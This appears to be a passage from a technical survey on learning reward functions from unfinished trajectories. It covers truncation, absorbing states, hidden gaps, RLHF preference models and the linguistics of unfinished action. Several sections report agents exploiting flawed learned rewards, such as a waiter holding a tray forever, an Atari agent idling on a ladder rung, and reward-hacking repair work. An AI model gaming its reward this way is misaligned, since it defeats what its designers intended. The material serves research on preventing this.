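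$$\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i) = \sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\left[\nabla r_\theta(s_i,a_i) + \gamma\nabla V_\theta(s_{i+1}) - \nabla V_\theta(s_i)\right]$$

As with the distances in the prefix formula, the values of the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\,\nabla r_\theta(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^{t+1}\nabla V_\theta(s_{t+1}) - \nabla V_\theta(s_0)$$

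The gradient of a state's value is the expected discounted sum of $\nabla r_\theta$ from that state onwards under the policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is the expected discounted count of each feature. The first term therefore describes the observed prefix, the second describes the filled-in ending and the third describes the program's own path from the start. Apart from the penalty and a change of sign, these three terms make up the gradient in Liu and Zhu's Lemma 1. They show that the formula is correct on average when chance affects the next state.

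A trajectory's ending adds no evidence itself, but it enters the calculation because how sensible a step looks depends on what the agent can do afterwards. The prefix formula for goal recognition accounts for the future similarly, through the remaining distance to each goal.

The cancellation requires the weights $\gamma^i$, which an ordinary likelihood would not include. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an action a hundred steps into the trajectory counts only 37% as much as the first. This is a drawback because later steps are often more informative, as when a waiter walks straight ahead before turning towards a table.

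A milder form of circularity remains. If the program's current estimate is that she is going to cell 5, its own path and the joined path both run through cells 1 to 5, so the estimate doesn't change. The same happens if the estimate is cell 3, because both paths stop there. The prefix fits both destinations, so the program's choice depends on its initial estimate. That is acceptable as long as nobody treats a stable estimate as a confirmed one. The program also improves its policy only once per step, so early on the filled-in ending may be a poor plan even under its current reward estimate.

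### The prior, the guarantees and the tests

The starting guess $\bar\theta$ comes from related tasks in which other agents act in the same environment but have different goals. For each task, the program fits a reward function to one trajectory and tests it on many others. It then adjusts $\bar\theta$ so that fitting to a single trajectory works well across the tasks. If most waiters in the related tasks walked to the end of the corridor, the program would predict that this one will too.

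Liu and Zhu prove upper limits on the program's regret, which in online learning means its extra loss compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. If the rewards are linear in $\theta$, the total regret over $T$ steps grows no faster than $\log T$. For other reward functions, they prove a limit on "local" regret, which measures how far the program is from a point where small changes to $\theta$ would no longer help. Local regret grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}\log T$, so its average per step shrinks towards zero.

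The local guarantee is weak because even a program that never changed its starting guess would satisfy it. The weights $\gamma^t$ keep the total loss bounded however long the trajectory is, and the local regret averages that loss over the number of steps, so it shrinks toward zero as the trajectory gets longer. Neither result shows that the program finds the agent's actual reward function.

The experiments give more direct evidence. In three of them, a simulated robot had to hold a target speed, with 50 related tasks for learning the prior and ten for testing. A fourth experiment used real 2021 prices for 30 stocks and an investor whose reward was profit minus a penalty for buying volatile stocks. The table shows the average total reward of the learned policies after the program had seen the whole trajectory. Higher is better, and the best possible score for the robots is 0.

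| Task | Filled-in ending and prior | Filled-in ending, no prior | Prefix only, with prior | Prefix only, no prior | Complete trajectory from the outset | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah robot | −215 | −387 | −548 | −765 | −209 | −182 |
| Walker robot | −655 | −892 | −962 | −1,349 | −648 | −634 |
| Hopper robot | −477 | −670 | −691 | −1,112 | −456 | −422 |
| Stock trading | 387 | 257 | 192 | 72 | 390 | 403 |

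The prior and the filled-in ending both helped, and the method that used both nearly matched one that had the complete trajectory from the start. With HalfCheetah, it came close to the expert after 400 of 1,000 steps, but without the prior it needed more than 900. In the stock experiment, the method with both came close after 140 of 252 trading days.

However, a robot that holds a steady speed reveals its goal almost from the start, so these tests provide little evidence about destinations that the agent hasn't reached. Another experiment, closer to the corridor problem, simulated a gunman walking 140 steps from a door to a target in a building. The learned reward did not reveal the target after 40 steps, nearly located it after 60 and located it precisely after 80. Those 80 steps were 57% of the path, and the policy learned from them reached the target every time.

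### What is the last state worth?

Programs that estimate values must also assign a value to the last recorded state. When the waiter in the earlier example reached the door, her partial return was −3 and the value of being there was 7. If the program treats the end of the film as termination, it gives the future a value of zero and scores her trip at −3. If it treats the end as truncation, it adds the value of the last state and gets a bootstrapped return of 4, the same return she would get for the complete trip.

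*Gymnasium* (2024), a standard interface between learning programs and simulated environments, signals termination and truncation separately for this reason. In a racing game, an agent whose episode terminates after a fixed number of laps should optimise for exactly that many laps. If the episode is only truncated at that point, the agent should drive as though the race will continue.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when a learning program treats a time limit as a true ending. The program normally updates its estimate of a state's value towards $r + \gamma \hat v(s')$, the reward it just received plus the discounted estimated value of the next state. At a true ending it should use $r$ alone. Pardo and colleagues found that programs often did this at time limits too, so their value estimates left out the rewards they would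 have received if the episode had continued.

Correcting this had a large effect on a simulated one-legged robot. After training in episodes of a few hundred steps, it could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from this correction, especially for two simulated robots that often reached the time limit.

The correction depends on a good estimate of the last state's value. In IRL that estimate comes from the learned reward function, so an error in the reward carries over into the score of an unfinished trajectory. If a program stores many recordings end to end, it can also mistake the first state of the next recording for the continuation of a truncated one. *rl-triton* (2026), a software library for these calculations, therefore takes a separate continuation value for each truncated recording.

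### How far ahead does the agent look?

In one experiment, Pardo and colleagues used a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, a penalty of 1 for each move, and a limit of three steps per episode. A program that was given the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could reach it in time, and otherwise stood still. Another program, which treated the time limit as truncation, learned to head for the goal worth 50 from anywhere.

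These two agents have the same rewards but plan over different horizons. An observer who assumed that the first agent had unlimited time would conclude that it preferred whichever goal was nearer, or, when it stood still, that it wanted neither. Discounting causes a similar ambiguity. If we ignore the cost of moves, an agent that chooses a reward of 20 two steps away over a reward of 50 five steps away may have too little time to reach the farther goal, or it may have plenty of time but a discount factor $\gamma$ below about 0.74. It may also value the nearer goal more than the observer supposes. To separate these explanations, the observer would need to watch the agent with different amounts of time left.

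The horizon can also change how the end of a trajectory looks. When Pardo and colleagues' hopping robot was given the time limit, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. An observer who didn't know about the limit would probably call this a fall.

### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

If a program handles endings badly, it can learn to avoid finishing or to finish as soon as possible. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports this problem in GAIL and related methods. In these methods, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that an action came from the expert rather than from the policy in training. The program turns $D$ into a reward, so the policy earns more by acting like the expert.

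One common version of the reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative. The program implicitly gives zero reward to everything after an episode ends, so the policy can gain by delaying the end. For example, if the expert goes from the kitchen to the door and then to the table, the policy might go back to the kitchen and to the door again before going to the table, to collect more reward.

Half of the expert's steps and half of the policy's go from the kitchen to the door, so $D$ is 0.5 there and the reward is 0.69. The step to the table makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the policy's, so $D$ is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The expert never goes back to the kitchen, so $D$ is 0 there and the step earns 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44, so the policy does better by taking the detour even though the discriminator correctly classifies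 the step back as the policy's.

Another common version of the reward, $\log D$, is never positive, so every step is a penalty and the policy gains by ending the episode early. A third version can have either sign, but it is mostly negative early in training, because an untrained policy is easy for the discriminator to distinguish from the expert. Adding a constant to the waiter's rewards causes the same problem, since it can make her wander forever instead of delivering lunch.

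The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues gave the hopping robot a discriminator that always output 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. Without any demonstrations, the robot reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright was most of the task. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the same form of reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

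Their solution uses an absorbing state, which an episode enters when it ends and never leaves. The program learns this state's reward from the demonstrations instead of fixing it at zero. If the expert's episodes end at the table, the program treats being finished there as expert behaviour and rewards it. With this change, the program quickly learned both tasks with the arm. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes as a drawback that the change turns a task of limited length into an endless one and requires programmers to modify the environment.

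Kostrikov and colleagues' program adds the absorbing state only to trajectories that actually ended. If it also added one to the recording that stops at cell 3, the discriminator would learn that experts finish there, repeating the mistake from the corridor example.

### Gaps in the middle

A gap in the middle of a record is easier to handle than a missing ending, because the observer knows where the agent was before and after the gap. The likelihood of the gap is the total probability of all the ways the agent could have got from one place to the other. For example, if cameras cover only the kitchen and the dining room, we add the probability that the waiter took the corridor to the probability that she went through the bar.

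Adding up all these paths can take a lot of computation. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes two shortcuts. The first counts features only in the states that the observer can see, which can lose important information if the agent cares about something in the hidden states. The second uses expectation-maximisation (EM) to estimate what happened in the hidden states. *A Hierarchical Bayesian model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (2021) explains that the program fills in the missing behaviour using its latest reward function, fits a new one to the result, and repeats.

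Expectation-maximisation (EM) is circular in much the same way as filling in an ending. It can also settle on a reward function that no small change would improve, even though a very different one fits better. Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, say that EM tends to have this problem and to be slow. Their method instead sums over the hidden steps, and it outperformed an earlier method when a robot learned to sort onions.

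Mai, Low and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, found a fast way to sum over the routes that could fill a gap, by solving systems of linear equations. They tested it on 1,832 taxi journeys through a network of 7,288 road links, removing one stretch from each journey. When they removed less than 40% of the links on average, all the methods did about equally well. As the share rose to 90%, their method did clearly better. EM then did worse than ignoring the gaps, because to save time it considered only routes of up to five or eight links.

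Mai and colleagues always kept each journey's origin and destination, so their results don't show how well the method would work if the ending were missing. Handling that case would also require summing over the possible destinations, weighting each by its prior probability.

Other demonstrations of the same movement can help locate the part missing from an unfinished one. *Spacetime Splines for Adaptive Robot Motions* (2026) treats each partial demonstration as an unknown stretch of a movement that all the demonstrations share, and jointly estimates the movement's shape and the part each demonstration covers. An observer who has seen a movement before can thus estimate how much of it remains, which is impossible from a single unfamiliar prefix. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) uses incomplete demonstrations only to guide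 an agent's exploration as it learns a task.

The record may also lack information that the agent had at every step. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose treatment A for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest. If the data omit blood pressure, standard IRL may infer that B is better and that the doctors are wrong 25% of the time. Benac and colleagues instead assume that the doctors chose well, and calculate the smallest amount of missing information that would make their choices look optimal. This method can't recover the missing information, and it would treat real mistakes as good choices.

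The recorded data may not show why a trajectory stopped early. For example, if a fire alarm sends a waiter out of the building, a film without sound may not show why the waiter left.

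## What do people's judgments of unfinished segments reveal?

Engineers also deliberately cut recordings short to learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of clips. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised this form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017. Most clips begin and end in the middle of an activity, so what a choice reveals depends on how the person accounted for what the clips left out.

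### Three ways to score a segment

To learn from these answers, a program needs an assumption about how a judge's choice depends on the reward function. It usually gives each segment $\sigma$ a score $f(\sigma)$ and assumes that the judge tends to pick the higher score, with errors like those of a Boltzmann-rational agent:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[f(\sigma_1)-f(\sigma_2)]}}$$

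If the scores are equal, the judge is equally likely to pick either segment. If one segment's score is 4 higher, the judge picks it 98% of the time. The program searches for the reward function that makes the judge's actual answers most probable.

Most researchers use the partial return as the score, which is $\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t$ for a segment of $n$ steps. This assumes that judges add up the rewards within a clip and ignore everything else. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret instead, and prefer the segment with less of it. If actions have predictable effects, the regret of a segment that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_n$ is

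$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n)\right]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the value of state $s$. The term in square brackets is the bootstrapped return, which Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy proposed as a score in 2024.

Suppose a waiter is five steps from a table and each step takes one unit of effort. In one clip she takes two steps towards the table, and in the other she takes two steps away.

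| | Two steps towards | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value of the last state | −3 | −7 |
| Bootstrapped return | −5 | −9 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

Judges should choose between these clips at random if they compare partial returns, but should prefer the steps towards the table 98% of the time if they compare regrets.

Here regret is the same quantity as the excess cost in goal recognition. A goal recogniser uses it to infer the agent's goal, while a judge who already knows the goal can use it to assess how well the agent is doing.

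Knox and colleagues give a more dramatic example. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape is penalised and the crash is never shown. The second has less regret, and the researchers suspect most readers will prefer it.

Regret and bootstrapped return predict the same choice when both segments start in the same state, because $V^*(s_0)$ cancels. Their predictions can differ when the starting states do. A waiter who starts one step from the table and takes one step back has a bootstrapped return of −3 and a regret of 2. A waiter who starts nine steps away and walks towards the table has a bootstrapped return of −9 and a regret of 0. A judge who compares bootstrapped returns prefers the first waiter for being nearer, while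 a judge who compares regrets prefers the second for walking the right way.

They can also disagree when chance affects the outcome, because the formula above would count bad luck as regret. The general definition of regret therefore sums $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ over the steps, where each term is how much worse the action was, on average, than the best one available. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return and a high bootstrapped return, but their regret is still above zero if the ticket was a bad bet.

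### Why the missing ending matters

Many different reward functions make the same behaviour best, but partial returns can rank unfinished segments differently under each of them. Suppose we give every state a potential, a number $\Phi(s)$ that is zero wherever the activity really ends, and add $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward for each step. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described such changes as a way to give an agent more guidance without altering which behaviour is best. An agent can't gain extra reward by going back and forth, because moving away subtracts exactly what moving closer added.

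Over a segment, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, so the partial return changes by $\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. For complete trajectories, $\Phi(s_n)$ is zero, so if they start in the same state, their returns all change by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. For unfinished segments, the change also depends on where each one stops.

For example, let the potential be minus the number of steps to the table. Each step towards the table now earns 0 and each step away earns −2, so the partial returns of the two clips are 0 and −4. Reversing the sign of the potential swaps these returns. The waiter's best course is the same in both cases, provided the corridor has an end so that she can't walk away for ever. Yet a judge who compares partial returns should prefer the steps towards the table 98% of the time under the first reward function and 2% under the second.

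Regret does not change. The new value of each state is $V^*(s) - \Phi(s)$, so the regret becomes

$$V^*(s_0) - \Phi(s_0) - \left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0) + V^*(s_n) - \Phi(s_n)\right]$$

and every potential cancels. The disadvantage is that if people judge by regret, no number of judgments can tell us which of these reward functions they have. We can learn which actions they think are best, but not how they divide the credit among the steps.

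### Which score do people use?

Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Moving a van costs 1 or 2 per step, depending on the road surface. The van can also collect coins worth 1 and hit roadblocks that cost 1. The game ends when the van reaches its destination, for a reward of 50, or hits a sheep, for a penalty of 50. The instructions gave all these amounts in dollars.

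After practising, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 judgments from 50 people. They measured how well each model predicted these judgments, using a loss that is lower for better predictions. Guessing scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57, which is roughly equivalent to giving the person's actual answer a probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret predicted better than partial return, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

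Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment in which the van's position improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. They therefore considered where a segment started and ended as well as the rewards within it.

Using regret also helped a program learn from the judgments. With about 20 to 90 judgments, a program that assumed regret learned near-optimal driving more often than one that assumed partial return. With about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected a second batch of judgments solely to improve the partial-return program's results. Without that batch, that program drove worse than one that moved at random.

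An important limit is that participants already knew the value of everything in the game, so the study tested how people apply rewards they have been taught rather than how they express their own. But the researchers made the best route hard to work out from most squares, which should have made regret a worse predictor of people's judgments.

### What unlimited judgments could reveal

Knox and colleagues also considered a case in which people follow one of the models exactly and judge every possible pair of segments infinitely many times. They asked whether a program could then recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

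If people judge segments by regret, their judgments provably reveal the best actions in every state. Only segments made up entirely of best actions have zero regret, so these segments rank above all others. The proof holds even if judges make errors, as long as they choose the segment with less regret more than half the time.

Partial return can fail when trajectories vary in length. Adding a constant to every reward can make it best for the waiter never to reach the table. But the same constant raises the partial returns of both two-step clips by the same amount, so the predicted judgments don't change.

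It can also fail when judges make no errors. Suppose a bet has an equal chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. A judge who compares outcomes will prefer winning to not betting, and not betting to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the bet is worth taking only if the prize is 11. Occasional errors would help, because people make fewer of them when the difference between outcomes is large, so the error rate reveals the size of the prize.

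If each segment is a single step, its partial return doesn't depend on the discount factor. The judgments therefore can't reveal how much the person cares about later rewards, even though that can change which policy is best.

These proofs don't show that real judgments contain this much information. The regret model assumes that judges can recognise the best action, which is a strong assumption if they have never done the task.

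### Mistaking regret for reward

Many programs assume that people judge segments by partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out what such a program learns if people actually judge by regret. The program fits a number to each action so that the totals over segments explain the judgments. The best fit is the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is the action's regret with its sign reversed. It is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for any other. In the corridor, a step towards the table gets 0 and a step away gets −2, just as if we had added $V^*$ as a potential.

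If the program learns these numbers exactly, treating them as rewards does no harm. The most reward an agent can get is 0, which it gets by always taking the best action. It doesn't need to plan ahead, and the discount factor makes no difference.

The danger comes from small errors. For example, adding 2 to each number doesn't change any comparison between segments of equal length. A step towards the table would then earn 2 and a step away 0, so the waiter could pace back and forth for ever and earn 2 on each round trip. Knox and colleagues found that errors matter only if the highest learned reward in some state is not 0, and that the result then depends on how much an agent can earn by going in a loop. They recommend choosing the action with the highest number in each state, which avoids the problem because adding a constant doesn't change which action has the highest number.

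### Mistaking means for ends

Mistaking a state's value for its reward can do far more harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A helpful assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. But if it treats every choice as evidence of immediate reward, it will always conclude that she likes vegetables.

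The paper shows how bad this mistake can be in an example with three states, which we can set in a restaurant:

- In the kitchen, the waiter earns 0 per step. If she looks out for an order, one is ready with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and she picks up the tray. She can also choose to ignore the orders and stay there.
- With the tray in her hands, she earns −1 per step. She can serve lunch on the next step or keep standing there.
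- Serving lunch earns $M$, and she then always returns to the kitchen.

Let $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/100$. If she serves every order, each one takes her an average of 100 steps in the kitchen, then one step with the tray and one step serving. She earns 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best she can do. The worst she can do is hold the tray forever, which earns −1 per step.

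Suppose a judge compares single steps by their bootstrapped return. Holding the tray has a negative immediate reward, but its value is high because it saves a wait of about 100 steps. If we set the value of being in the kitchen to 0, holding the tray is worth 18.6 and serving lunch 19.8. A program that assumes the judge compares steps by partial return learns these three values as immediate rewards.

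A waiter trained on these rewards would earn 38.4 in 102 steps by serving every order, or 0.38 per step. She would earn 18.6 per step by standing still with the tray, so she would never serve lunch, which is the worst possible behaviour by the true rewards.

More judgments of this kind would not expose the error. When the judge compares serving lunch with holding on to the tray, the difference in value is 1.19, so the judge prefers serving 77% of the time. The learned rewards predict exactly the same percentage. They are wrong only about what happens when an agent can collect the reward for holding the tray repeatedly.

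The paper proves three results:

- Theorem 1 covers rewards that mix the true reward with the value, $(1-\beta)r + \beta V^*$, up to a change of scale or an added constant. In the three-state example, even a slight mixture leads to the worst behaviour if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough.
- Theorem 2 covers any task with a finite number of states. If judges compare single steps from the same state by bootstrapped return, and these comparisons link all the states, then a program that assumes partial return learns the value function plus a constant. It needs unlimited data to do so.
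- Theorem 3 combines the two. In the three-state example, a program that learns in this way ends up with the worst behaviour whenever $M > (1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2)/(1-\varepsilon^2)$. With $\varepsilon = 1/100$, any $M$ above about 1.01 is enough.

With $M = 20$, a mixture of about 6% value and 94% reward is enough to keep the waiter standing there. At 10% value, holding the tray earns 0.96 per step, while serving every order earns 0.21.

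Mistaking value for reward does a lot of harm, while mistaking regret for reward can do none, even though both scores predict the same choices between segments with the same start. The harm depends on how the program stores what it learns. In the corridor, a step towards the table from five steps away leads to a state worth −4, and a step away leads to one worth −6. A program that gives rewards to actions can record 0 and −2. One that gives rewards only to states, as in Marklund and colleagues' example, has to record −4 and −6, or both numbers plus a constant. The two rewards differ by 2 in either case. But if regret is learned exactly, no action gets a reward above 0, whereas a valuable state can give a positive reward on every visit.

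Theorems 1 and 3 apply only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the agent can rarely reach high-reward states but can easily stay in a state that is valuable only as a step towards them. They leave a general proof to future work and acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. With longer segments, the program should learn some combination of the two.

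They point to a possible case in work by Borja Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. This fits the theory, though a single game can't rule out other errors in the learned reward.

### Building regret into the program

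An obvious remedy is a learning program that assumes people judge segments by regret. This takes more computation, because the optimal value of each state, $V^*$, depends on the reward function the program is still learning. Knox and colleagues reduced the computation by preparing a set of policies in advance and using the best of them to approximate $V^*$. They tested this only on small grids with a few reward features.

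In 2023 Joey Hejna and colleagues used the regret model to derive contrastive preference learning, which learns a policy without a separate reward function. For a Boltzmann-rational policy, the log-probability of an action equals its advantage under that policy, so the advantages in a segment add up to the log-probability of its actions. The method can therefore train a policy to make the actions in the preferred segments more probable than those in the rejected ones.

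### Comparing complete trajectories

Engineers can also avoid the problem by using uncut recordings. If actions have predictable effects and two trajectories start in the same state and run to a real end, the value of the last state is zero, and partial return and regret predict the same judgment. Suppose the waiter walks straight to the table in five steps in one recording, and in the other takes two steps away first and needs nine. The returns are −5 and −9 and the regrets are 0 and 4, so the recordings differ by 4 on either measure.

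*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses judgments of whole trajectories partly for this reason. A person writes a rough reward function, and the program learns a correction to it. People compare trajectories from the program's current policy with those from a safe reference policy. When the rough reward function ranks a pair wrongly, the program tries to lower the reward for the worse trajectory before raising it for the better one. On a set of tasks where agents tend to exploit flaws in their rewards, the method needed far fewer judgments than learning a reward function from scratch.

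That result reflects the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the complete trajectories helped. Judges also take longer to watch complete trajectories, and one answer about a long trajectory gives little information about which part of it was good. A recording that ended because of a time limit is still an unfinished segment, however long it is.

### Teaching people to judge differently

If a program's assumption about how people judge segments is wrong, another option is to change how people judge them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in a similar delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In one experiment, they displayed each segment's partial return or regret beside it. In others, they taught people to calculate one of these scores, or changed only the wording of the question. The usual question was "Which path do you prefer?"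 They asked which path had better immediate outcomes when they wanted people to judge by partial return, and which path reflected better decision-making when they wanted people to judge by regret.

| Method | Target score | People in group | Judgments closer to target? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the score | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
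| Training | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
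| New question, game with chance | Regret | 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

"Change in expected return" is the bootstrapped return minus the value of the first state. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage people to judge segments by this measure, but it significantly moved their judgments towards regret instead.

Displaying the score isn't practical, because an engineer who could calculate it would already know the reward function. The other experiments were small, and their statistical tests seem to treat each judgment as independent, although 9 or 10 people in each group made dozens of them. The researchers assessed the learned rewards by comparing curves, without a formal test.

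People trained to use partial return followed the instructions, but in the original game their judgments led to worse learned rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information partial return leaves out. Judges who learn to ignore what comes after a clip no longer give the program information about it. Training people to use regret did not carry over to the new game, perhaps because the calculation had tired them. They also had less room to improve, since untrained people's judgments in the new game already fitted regret better than the judgments of people trained to use partial return fitted partial return.

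### What the judge expects next

Regret and bootstrapped return are usually calculated as if the agent will act perfectly after the clip ends, but a person judging the clip may expect it to do much worse. Suppose one clip shows a trainee carrying soup through a crowded bar, and another shows her taking the longer, empty corridor. Even if neither clip shows a spill, judges will prefer the corridor unless they expect her to keep her balance in the bar.

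*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces $A^*$ in the regret model with the advantage under the policy the judge expects the agent to follow. This also affects judgments of complete trajectories, since an agent that learns from a successful drive along a cliff edge may copy it imperfectly and fall off.

The researchers simulated judges and agents on a grid with a cliff to see how much these expectations matter. The agents sometimes acted at random, and the judges assumed a rate of random actions that could be right or wrong. The table shows the average return after training.

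| Rate the judge assumes | Actual rate 0% | Actual rate 10% | Actual rate 30% | Actual rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate judges got the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was for agents that acted randomly 10% of the time, where assuming that they never did gave a better result. At 30%, the advantage of an accurate judge was small enough to be uncertain. Dandekar and colleagues also prove that if a judge's estimate of one action's long-run return is off by $\delta$, the trained agent loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The proof assumes error-free judgments of single steps, and the bound is loose, at 100 times $\delta$ when $\gamma = 0.99$.

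A further experiment tested whether expectations affect real judgments. Before comparing 15 pairs of driving clips, some participants watched a video of the car driving safely, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched neither. Every clip in the comparisons showed legal driving, but one clip in each pair was faster and left less room for error. The analysis included 46 people per group. Those who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious clips more strongly than those who had seen safe driving did ($p = 0.015$), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video.

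The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, so it may not represent their less certain judgments. Even so, people who watched the same kinds of clips judged them differently depending on what they had seen the car do before. Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing judges recordings of the agent's current behaviour at intervals during training. The recordings should be representative, because an engineer who left out the failures could steer the judgments.

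## Does an intention depend on how the action turns out?

If a truck hits a pedestrian halfway across a street, she was crossing the street but did not cross it. If she had only been out for a walk, it would be true both that she was walking and that she walked. The linguist David Dowty named this difference the imperfective paradox in 1979. Zucchi (2021) points out in *Progressive*, a survey of the subject, that it is a puzzle rather than a paradox. The puzzle is how "she was crossing the street" can be true if no crossing took place.

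Crossing a street has a built-in end, but walking does not. Any reasonably long part of a walk is already walking, while a crossing also needs a result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* describes as being on the other side. Aristotle similarly wrote that a person who is seeing has already seen, but a person who is learning has not yet learnt.

An account of unfinished action has to work without intention, even if intention matters in particular cases. *The Progressive in English* (Parsons, 1989) considers using intention to solve the puzzle, which would mean that she was crossing because she meant to reach the other side. If someone who is building a house sits down for a rest, her intention may be all that distinguishes her from someone who has given up. But a river, which has no intentions, can also be undercutting its bank.

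### Three accounts of an unfinished crossing

In his own account, Dowty considers every possible world that matches ours up to now and then takes its normal course. He calls these "inertia worlds". A woman is crossing the street if she gets across in all of them. She still counts as crossing if lightning then strikes her, because lightning is not part of the normal course of events. However, the linguist Frank Vlach objected in 1981 that the account fails with the truck. A second before the collision, the normal course of events is that the truck hits her, so Dowty's account implies that she isn't crossing.

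Ignoring the truck and letting only her crossing take its normal course runs into a counterexample in Landman's *The Progressive* (1992). A weak swimmer sets out from France across the Atlantic. If she sinks after an hour, she was not crossing the Atlantic. But if a miracle carries her all the way, someone who watches a film of her first half hour could truthfully say that, against all expectation, she was crossing the Atlantic. That half hour is the same in both cases, and its normal continuation would not take her to America in either.

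Portner (1998), in *The progressive in modal semantics*, keeps the idea of normal continuations but makes them depend on which facts we treat as relevant. We hold fixed the facts that bear on whether she can finish, such as her stamina, and suppose that nothing interrupts her. If she does get across, we were wrong about her stamina and have to correct that assumption. A tossed coin is harder for this account. Portner thinks that whether a coin in the air "is landing heads" depends on what information the speakers consider relevant. Zucchi replies that once the coin has landed heads, it sounds odd to deny that it was landing heads on the grounds that it could have landed tails.

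Landman's account follows the action itself:

1. Follow the action in the real world until it stops.
2. If it stopped short, go to the most similar possible world in which that obstacle did not stop it, and follow it there.
3. Keep removing obstacles one at a time, for as long as the person's own abilities gave her a reasonable chance of getting that far.
4. If the completed action appears anywhere along the way, she was doing it.

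If we remove one truck, or two in a row, the pedestrian gets across, because crossing a street is well within her abilities. The miraculous swimmer actually crosses the Atlantic, so we don't need to imagine the rest of the swim. Landman also considers a woman who attacks the Roman army alone and kills a few soldiers before one kills her. We can remove that soldier and perhaps the next, but she would soon have killed more soldiers than she plausibly could, so she was not wiping out the Roman army.

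Requiring a reasonable chance of completion causes problems in other cases. The talk *Processes, events, and the imperfective paradox* (Bar-Asher Siegal and Nadathur, 2025) describes Benny, who starts an ultramarathon knowing that he hasn't trained enough to finish. He means to go as far as he can. It seems true that he was running an ultramarathon when he collapsed, though he never had a chance of completing it.

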